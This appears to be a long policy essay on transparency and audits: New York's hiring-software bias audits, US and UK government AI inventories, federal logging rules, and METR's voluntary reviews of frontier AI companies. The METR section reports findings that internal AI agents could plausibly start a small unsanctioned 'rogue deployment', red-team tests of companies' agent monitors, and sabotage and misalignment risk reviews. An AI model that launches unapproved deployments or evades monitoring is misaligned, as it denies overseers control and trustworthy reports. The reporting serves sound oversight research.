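The reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, though hiring software might be as fair as the posted ratios suggest. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began searching for reports. It may have removed the report because it had stopped using the software, but it did not reply when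 the researchers contacted it.

An employer with a poor audit result has a good reason to hide it. A rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and Local Law 144 doesn't protect the employer from this. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise their clients to risk the city's fine rather than publish.

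The first section's inequality treated the penalty for refusing a mandate as certain. Here the employer can multiply the penalty by the chance that the city will ever impose it. Suppose that chance is 1% for a year of violations (the figures are invented), which makes the expected fine about $5,500. If publishing a bad audit raises the chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by two percentage points, publishing costs the employer $20,000 on average, so the employer doesn't publish. If the chance of a fine rose to 5%, the expected fine would be about $27,500, and the employer would publish.

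### Employers' objections

Employers also complained that the law was unclear. The city postponed enforcement from January to April 2023 because it had received so many comments on its draft rules, according to Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year*. It later postponed enforcement again, until July. Some of the confusion was reasonable, because an employer can know exactly what its software does and still be unsure whether the output carries more weight than a recruiter's opinion.

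Most employers also lease their software from a vendor, which keeps the model and its training data. The law makes the employer responsible because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. An employer may therefore have to publish figures about a program that neither it nor its auditor can examine properly. The rules limit the cost by letting employers that use the same program share an audit, provided each one that has already used it contributes its own data.

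The US Chamber of Commerce has raised similar concerns about a newer package of AI bills before the City Council. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the Chamber argues that broad definitions would cover routine software, and that overlapping penalties and private lawsuits would expose businesses to too much litigation.

Local Law 144 shows that narrow definitions also have drawbacks, because they can leave employers unsure whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. More employers would have to pay for audits, but they would be less likely to need a lawyer to tell them whether the law applied.

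The legal risk is harder to remove. Employers would probably publish more reports if they had a safe harbour, meaning a promise that they will not be liable for what they publish. But a blanket promise would also protect an employer that published evidence of discrimination and did nothing about it, so it would make more sense to protect employers only while they correct the problem.

Connecticut takes a different approach in a law that applies to hiring software from October 2027. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. The law gives employers a reason to test but does not require an audit, so an employer can keep a bad result to itself.

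Some New York employers have stopped using the software, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The fishing boats that gave up set nets avoided cameras in the same way. Applicants benefit only if the people who now read their applications are less biased than the software was, but employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

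### Two complaints in two years

The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This was never likely to work, because applicants are supposed to learn about the software from the employer's notice, and if the employer sends no notice, they may not know there is anything to complain about.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The department received just two complaints about the law in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

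The state auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's public helpline, to report violations. Only three of 12 calls reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that on one call, the operator advised the auditor to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt's firm advises employers on these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

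The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and how the companies posted the results.

The auditors found 17 potential breaches of particular requirements among the 32 companies. One company could account for several of these, so the count does not show that 17 companies broke the law. Some summaries make the findings sound worse than they were. For example, GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state AI laws, contrasts one violation found by the city with 17 found by the auditors.

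The choice of companies is more troubling than the count. The department took the names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had therefore made some attempt to comply, and the review could not have found an employer that used the software but published no audit.

### The department's response

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. She described the department's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

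The department replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This offers little reassurance because the department had looked only at employers with published audits. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their software.

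The city agency that enforces the law declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations that the state auditors had identified. The improvements it accepted should make the published audits more reliable, but they do little about employers that have not published any.

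Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say it allows proactive enforcement. The text does not require a complaint before the city acts, so the department can at least check websites and bring cases on its own. It is harder to find out how much weight an employer gives its software if the employer discloses nothing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it mentions this power in connection with consumer protection law.

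The department has become more assertive since Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mamdani has given him more money and staff. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale now advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

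Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscription cancellations, so the department will have to divide its attention between those and hiring audits. But it now has a research and analytics division, which could help it look for employers that use hiring software and haven't published an audit.

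## Governments' records of their own use of AI

Governments use AI to check travellers' faces, choose tax returns to audit and help doctors read medical scans. The United States and Britain require government bodies to publish records of these tools. American agencies now list thousands of uses, but their records often omit the safeguards on the riskiest ones. The American military doesn't have to publish a list.

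### What American agencies must list

President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses in December 2020, and Congress required them by law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to list the tools they were developing, testing or using, and any they had retired since the previous inventory. Agencies could report each of 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents, with a single declaration.

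The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that has fully deployed such a tool must answer nine more questions, including whether it has tested the tool, trained the operators and given people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously hinder critical work. The agency must then publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it.

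OMB's rule lets agencies leave national-security systems and most basic research out of their records of AI use. Agencies can also withhold an entry from the public if the law allows, but not to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. ICE's rule on body-camera footage, by contrast, allows faster release only if it is in the agency's own interests. OMB's rule is better, although each agency applies it to its own records.

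### A slow start

The first inventories were due by March 2022. That autumn, Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for inventories from 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had identified as AI users. They found none for 23 of them (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023).

Some of the published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers. This seems unlikely to have been concealment, because CBP had built a public website about the technology and published six privacy assessments. Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed a lack of staff, expertise and committed leadership, made worse by vague definitions of "AI" and "agency", but they did not rule out other explanations, such as agencies giving low priority to an order from an outgoing president.

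Several agencies published inventories after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. If the publicity prompted them, they could probably have complied sooner. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined.

### More entries, fewer reasons

The consolidated inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

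In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) traced 272 tools that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of these had fallen outside the new high-impact category, so their agencies no longer had to answer the questions about safeguards. Sixteen were listed as "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", an intermediate category that requires a written reason. The other 28 were listed as "not high-impact", which doesn't require a reason, and 18 of those entries didn't include one.

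The written reasons were often uninformative too. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its tools in the intermediate category, and that sentence only restated the official definition.

Some downgrades may be correct. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a lower bar than being the principal basis for it. But Das and colleagues say the definitions in both years used the principal-basis test. If Brookings is right, some tools lost the label because the standard changed.

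In either case, the agency itself judges how much weight its staff give the software. New York's employers make the same judgement about their hiring tools and have the same incentive to call the software a minor factor. Two offices in the Justice Department disagreed about PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

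Other entries lost detail without changing category. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex and age. In 2025 it left those answers blank. Das and colleagues found that most such losses came from the VA, while most gains in detail came from the Justice Department, which had left many questions blank the year before. Readers of the VA's inventory lost information, but this looks more like a change in how each department did its paperwork than an attempt to hide particular tools.

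### The April deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI tools or stop using them. According to Brookings, the 2025 inventories omitted some of the required information for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact tools.

The deadline led to some real changes. The VA filled in the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact tools and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that didn't meet the requirements. The Energy Department stopped classifying two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as high-impact. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update when FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* appeared later that month.

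Agencies rarely used waivers, and FedScoop identified only one in effect. This may be because an agency that downgrades a tool doesn't need a waiver or have to explain one publicly.

In its July update, Homeland Security downgraded a CBP tool that checks travellers' identities, without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about the tool's safeguards. It also moved ICE's licence-plate reader from deployed back to pilot and deleted its answers about that tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". A pilot can be exempt from the required safeguards if it is small and short.

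The same update contained some useful admissions. ICE disclosed that it had been using a translation tool since June 2025, although the previous inventory listed it as not yet deployed. The department also reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who called the translation entry "what a good disclosure looks like" but objected that it came a year late.

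### The tax investigators' missing tools

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025, up from ten in 2022. It considered 65 of them either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the agency.

Even the internal list omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. Officials responsible for missing entries had not realised that the rules covered software run by contractors, and the investigators said OMB's earlier instructions had been unclear. The investigators also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. That is a good reason to keep details from the public, but not to hide a tool's existence from the officials who oversee AI. GAO suggested a brief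 entry in the main inventory and a fuller one in a restricted list.

The IRS officials who managed the contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, did not know that the company used AI. In early 2025 the agency also suspended its quality checks on inventory entries because it had lost staff.

### Too few staff, or too little will

Much of the evidence points to a shortage of people and money. In January 2025, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* reported that 28 of 42 agencies' plans listed barriers to responsible AI use, most commonly a lack of resources, expertise and technical infrastructure. GAO's 2026 audit *Artificial Intelligence* found that the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first AI inventory until March 2026. The agency's officials couldn't explain the delay, citing missing documents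 and staff turnover.

Agencies have an interest in blaming gaps in their records on their budgets, and a shortage of staff cannot explain every gap. CBP deleted answers it had already written. The rules no longer required those answers once CBP had downgraded the tool, but keeping them would have taken no work. The rules did require a reason for the downgrade, and CBP gave none.

A staff shortage can also result from a decision by senior officials. Brookings reports that the government advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Officials who want to complete an inventory may be unable to because their superiors have cut the staff who would do it. The superiors may not have had the inventory in mind when they made the cuts, but they gave it little priority.

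Penalties might show which agencies are unable to comply and which are unwilling, but late or empty entries have had few consequences. It is unclear whether Homeland Security's high-impact tools had the safeguards between the April deadline and July, or whether the department stopped using any of the tools during that time.

Outsiders have few ways to check an inventory. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that inventories cover the uses agencies formally acknowledge and may miss everyday reliance on language models. It instead checks public documents for signs of AI-written text. Agencies cannot easily stop this check, but the check would not detect a face-matching tool or a score in a prisoner's file.

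### Britain's register

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in use since early 2022, began as a voluntary scheme for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. By about May 2024 they had published only six records. A year later there were 59, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

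In February 2024, the UK government announced that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. That December, its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out who and what the duty covered, and the government published a batch of new records the same day. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* dates the duty to 2025, perhaps because the government introduced it in phases.

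An announcement alone would probably not have been enough to get departments to publish their records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, that ministers' agreement did not mean teams would "immediately submit" their records. Her team therefore drew up a plan for working with departments. The government later promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the tools that departments had identified by March of that year. The OECD reports that it did. The total number of published records had reached 125 by about April 2026.

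The promise covered only tools that departments had identified, and it left out their associated public bodies, so meeting it does not show that the register is complete. The British total also can't be compared directly with the American one. Britain asks for records of tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, while the American inventories include planned and retired tools of many kinds. British bodies can withhold information that would harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a system.

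Requiring departments to publish records does not ensure that anyone can find or use them. Australia has required departments to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but many are hard to find or contain little of substance, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### Event logs

Unlike an inventory, which shows only that an agency has a tool, an event log can show what happened on a particular day. If a clerk opens a taxpayer's file at 2 a.m., changes it and deletes the earlier version, a good log records each action and the file involved, along with the time, the clerk's account and the network address. Investigators use such logs to trace hackers and can also use them to catch dishonest staff.

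After hackers entered federal systems in the SolarWinds attack, OMB (2021) ordered agencies to improve their logs. It set four tiers, from tier 0, "not effective", to tier 3, at which an agency meets every requirement. Agencies had until August 2023 to reach tier 3. Three of 23 did so, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023). Three were at tier 1 and 17 were at tier 0.

Some agencies in Tier 0 may have been doing better than the rating suggests, since the tier included agencies that had met some but not all of the most important requirements. Agencies blamed a lack of staff and technical difficulties with logging. These explanations are more convincing than they would be for the AI inventories, because storing logs is expensive and the agencies needed them to defend their own networks. But GAO recommended that 19 agencies meet the requirements in full, and all of those recommendations were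 still open in May 2026.

That month OMB withdrew the 2021 rule. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) explains that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) also describes the data as expensive to maintain and hard to analyse without advanced tools. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year.

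A narrower rule that agencies can follow may produce better records than an ambitious one they ignore. But the old rule ended immediately, while the new deadlines start only when the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes technical guidance, which was due by 20 August. Even if CISA met that date, agencies would have until 18 December to reach the first level and until July 2027 to reach the third. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned withdrawing the old rule before the new one was fully in place.

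The new rule is also of limited help in monitoring how agencies use AI. Its minimum list of events to log does not specifically include employees' questions to AI models or the models' answers. Agencies hold their own logs and must give them to CISA and the FBI on request after a known or suspected break-in. The rule gives no similar right of access to someone investigating an agency's own misconduct, though auditors may have access under other laws.

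### The military exemption

National-security systems are exempt from the logging rule and the AI inventories. There is a legitimate reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knew which software picks out targets or detects intruders could try to deceive it.

The exemption from the inventories covers the whole Defense Department, which is much broader than that purpose requires. A tool that sorts job applications for a military hospital would be exempt along with one that guides missiles. OMB tells civilian agencies to withhold only the sensitive details of an entry and publish the rest. It also requires them to publish the number of waived safeguards on tools they keep secret. The Defense Department could follow similar rules for its unclassified tools, and inspectors with security clearances could check the classified ones.

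For now, the public learns about military use of AI mostly from sources other than governments' own records. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic also sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

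In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about limits on use rather than monitoring, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon refused an audit. The Pentagon could keep full logs for its inspectors, or no records at all, whether or not it accepted the limits. It may also have objected to a private company restricting military decisions, without planning either of the uses that worried Anthropic.

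A promise not to use Claude for surveillance is of little use to Anthropic unless somebody can check it. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This suggests that Anthropic would have trouble monitoring the Pentagon itself, since the government could make a similar argument against letting a supplier see how the military uses its software. The government would find it harder to reject an inspector general or a congressional committee on those grounds.

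### Secrecy about the testing framework

The government has also withheld information about how it examines AI companies. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By early November, the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

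Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing the test questions would let companies train their models to pass, and publishing the results could reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse a model. These reasons do not justify withholding basic facts such as which office runs the tests, which companies take part and what happens when a model does badly.

Those facts matter more because the framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government is in practice licensing models. If so, officials could favour one company over another, and outsiders would have no way to tell. There is no evidence that they have, and the secrecy does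 not show that the tests are poor. But like the fishing footage in New Zealand, the withheld records are evidence about the regulator as well as the companies it regulates.

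## Outside reviews that AI companies have accepted voluntarily

Some AI companies have also let private outsiders examine them, including several frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general AI models. One of the frontier developers' main reviewers is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. California and European Union laws now require some disclosure, but the companies agreed to METR's reviews voluntarily. METR has criticised companies that let it in, sometimes severely. But the companies choose who reviews them and can usually remove evidence before the public reads the result.

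### What companies publish about themselves

Published information is the easiest thing for a company to offer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals where it got its training data and how much computing power it used. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

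Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for the first time, adding topics such as how companies acquire data and how people use their models. They also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so that only useful disclosures would earn points. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition dropped out, so even that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 58.

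Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 each company wrote a report for the index, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, 30% of the companies approached agreed to write one, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written reports in 2024. A company that declines to write a report may score lower without changing what it normally publishes, though declining is itself a move away from openness.

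Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but disclosed none of them in 2025. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and seven of them scored lower the second time. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved even though the new indicators applied to all nine companies.

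Companies that sell mainly to businesses were generally much more open, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. If customers treated silence as an admission of guilt, as the unravelling argument assumes, xAI would have had a strong reason to answer, but it apparently didn't expect a low score to do it much harm.

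The index gives points for disclosure, so a company can earn one by describing a weak safeguard, and a high score doesn't mean that the company is safe or that its statements are true. Most companies published the results of safety tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate a model's results because the model has already seen the questions.

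### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders need unpublished information to check a company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, three of them from METR, proposes AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At the first level, the auditor examines one AI system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. In the cold store example from the first section, the inspector would read one thermometer's log and trust the owner's word that it was complete. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and considers the risks of the company as a whole. The inspector would now read the repair bills, interview the cooks and look around the building. At the third level, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions. At the fourth, the auditor checks continuously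 and can rule out serious deception. The inspector could then rule out a second cold store hidden in the basement.

The proposal, published in January 2026, describes the first level as the peak of current practice. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible. An AI auditor therefore can't yet verify the assumption in Milgrom's model that the company has reported everything it knows.

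Auditors need to look beyond released products because some powerful models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. A rival could copy a training method, and attackers could breach an auditor's systems. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few members of the audit team could visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies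 already show secrets to financial auditors and prospective buyers on similar terms.

For now, each developer negotiates its own contract, and the public rarely sees the terms. The proposal warns that developers can substantially influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. It recommends standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, as factories in Gujarat used to do.

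### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

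METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months. The findings were unflattering to the companies, but they had no right to block publication. METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval.

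METR designed the process with help from staff at the companies. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have any of it removed or made anonymous. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the companies removed some interesting supporting details that did not meet that standard.

A company could also withdraw without the public knowing. If six companies had started the pilot and two had withdrawn after reading their private reports, the public report would still have listed four participants. There is no evidence that this happened, but under METR's terms it would have stayed secret. The four listed companies may therefore be the ones with the least to fear from the findings.

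METR openly described the compromises it made. It offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which may have made it easier to get all four to take part but meant that customers couldn't reward the safest company or avoid the worst.

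Reviewers depend on AI companies more for access than for money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but no donor can give it access to Anthropic's or Google's internal models. In Tirole's workshop, the worker could pay the engineer for a clean report. An AI company can instead offer its reviewer another invitation, and the reviewer may become more cautious about criticizing the company even if neither proposes a deal.

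Many developers did not take part in the pilot, including xAI, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It is unclear whether METR invited them, and their absence is weak evidence that they refused to cooperate, since xAI has given METR access for other work. Anyone can download the DeepSeek and Alibaba models that METR has tested, so it didn't need either company's involvement. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not how its developer uses it internally or how closely staff monitor it.

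METR has also tested companies' internal safeguards. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, after an Anthropic employee suggested it. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so the companies learned what to repair, though they had little to gain from the publicity.

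### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has allowed more scrutiny than the pilot required. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR also published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic released this first risk report as practice for obligations it might later add to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 and a later version, Opus 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review alongside METR's external one.

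METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. METR had read the unredacted report, interviewed key employees and asked whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower. Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions remained confidential. The public report omitted relatively short passages on matters such as training methods. METR judged these redactions justified on balance because the details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

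An earlier draft of that review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had corrected some of the problems between the two versions. A review should lead to such corrections, but they also meant that readers saw a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first submitted.

For each of the next two reviews, METR instead published one review of Anthropic's original report and another of a revised version, and told readers to start with the original. In March 2026 METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It also said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence Anthropic could not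 have had when it released the model.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the wording of the questions and said the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

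METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader who saw only that METR "agreed" would miss its doubts about the report's evidence.

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring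 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have blocked or redacted this review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The power to block or redact a review can influence what a reviewer writes even when it isn't used, but this review is critical enough that serious self-censorship is unlikely. Its more important limitation is that METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic has since promised evaluators deeper access, and *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can now use the company's internal systems much as employees do.

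### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR had already begun its most detailed study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. The study resembles the second assurance level more than the first, because METR could check Anthropic's statements against the company's records and look beyond a single model.

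METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence included an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis.

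METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't properly check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a serious reason for the redactions, because if Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the details could help every competitor do the same, including careless ones. But the company would also want to keep such a discovery secret for commercial reasons. Both motives would lead it to remove the same passages, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

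The terms did stop Anthropic from hiding that it had made redactions, because METR could say whether there were any and whether its own findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, whereas viewers of ICE's selectively released body-camera footage often don't.

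The study also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of the August report said AI had increased research speed by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. Its best estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

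The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the possibility that mattered most to people worried about rapid progress. The public learned of the omission only because METR had read both versions.

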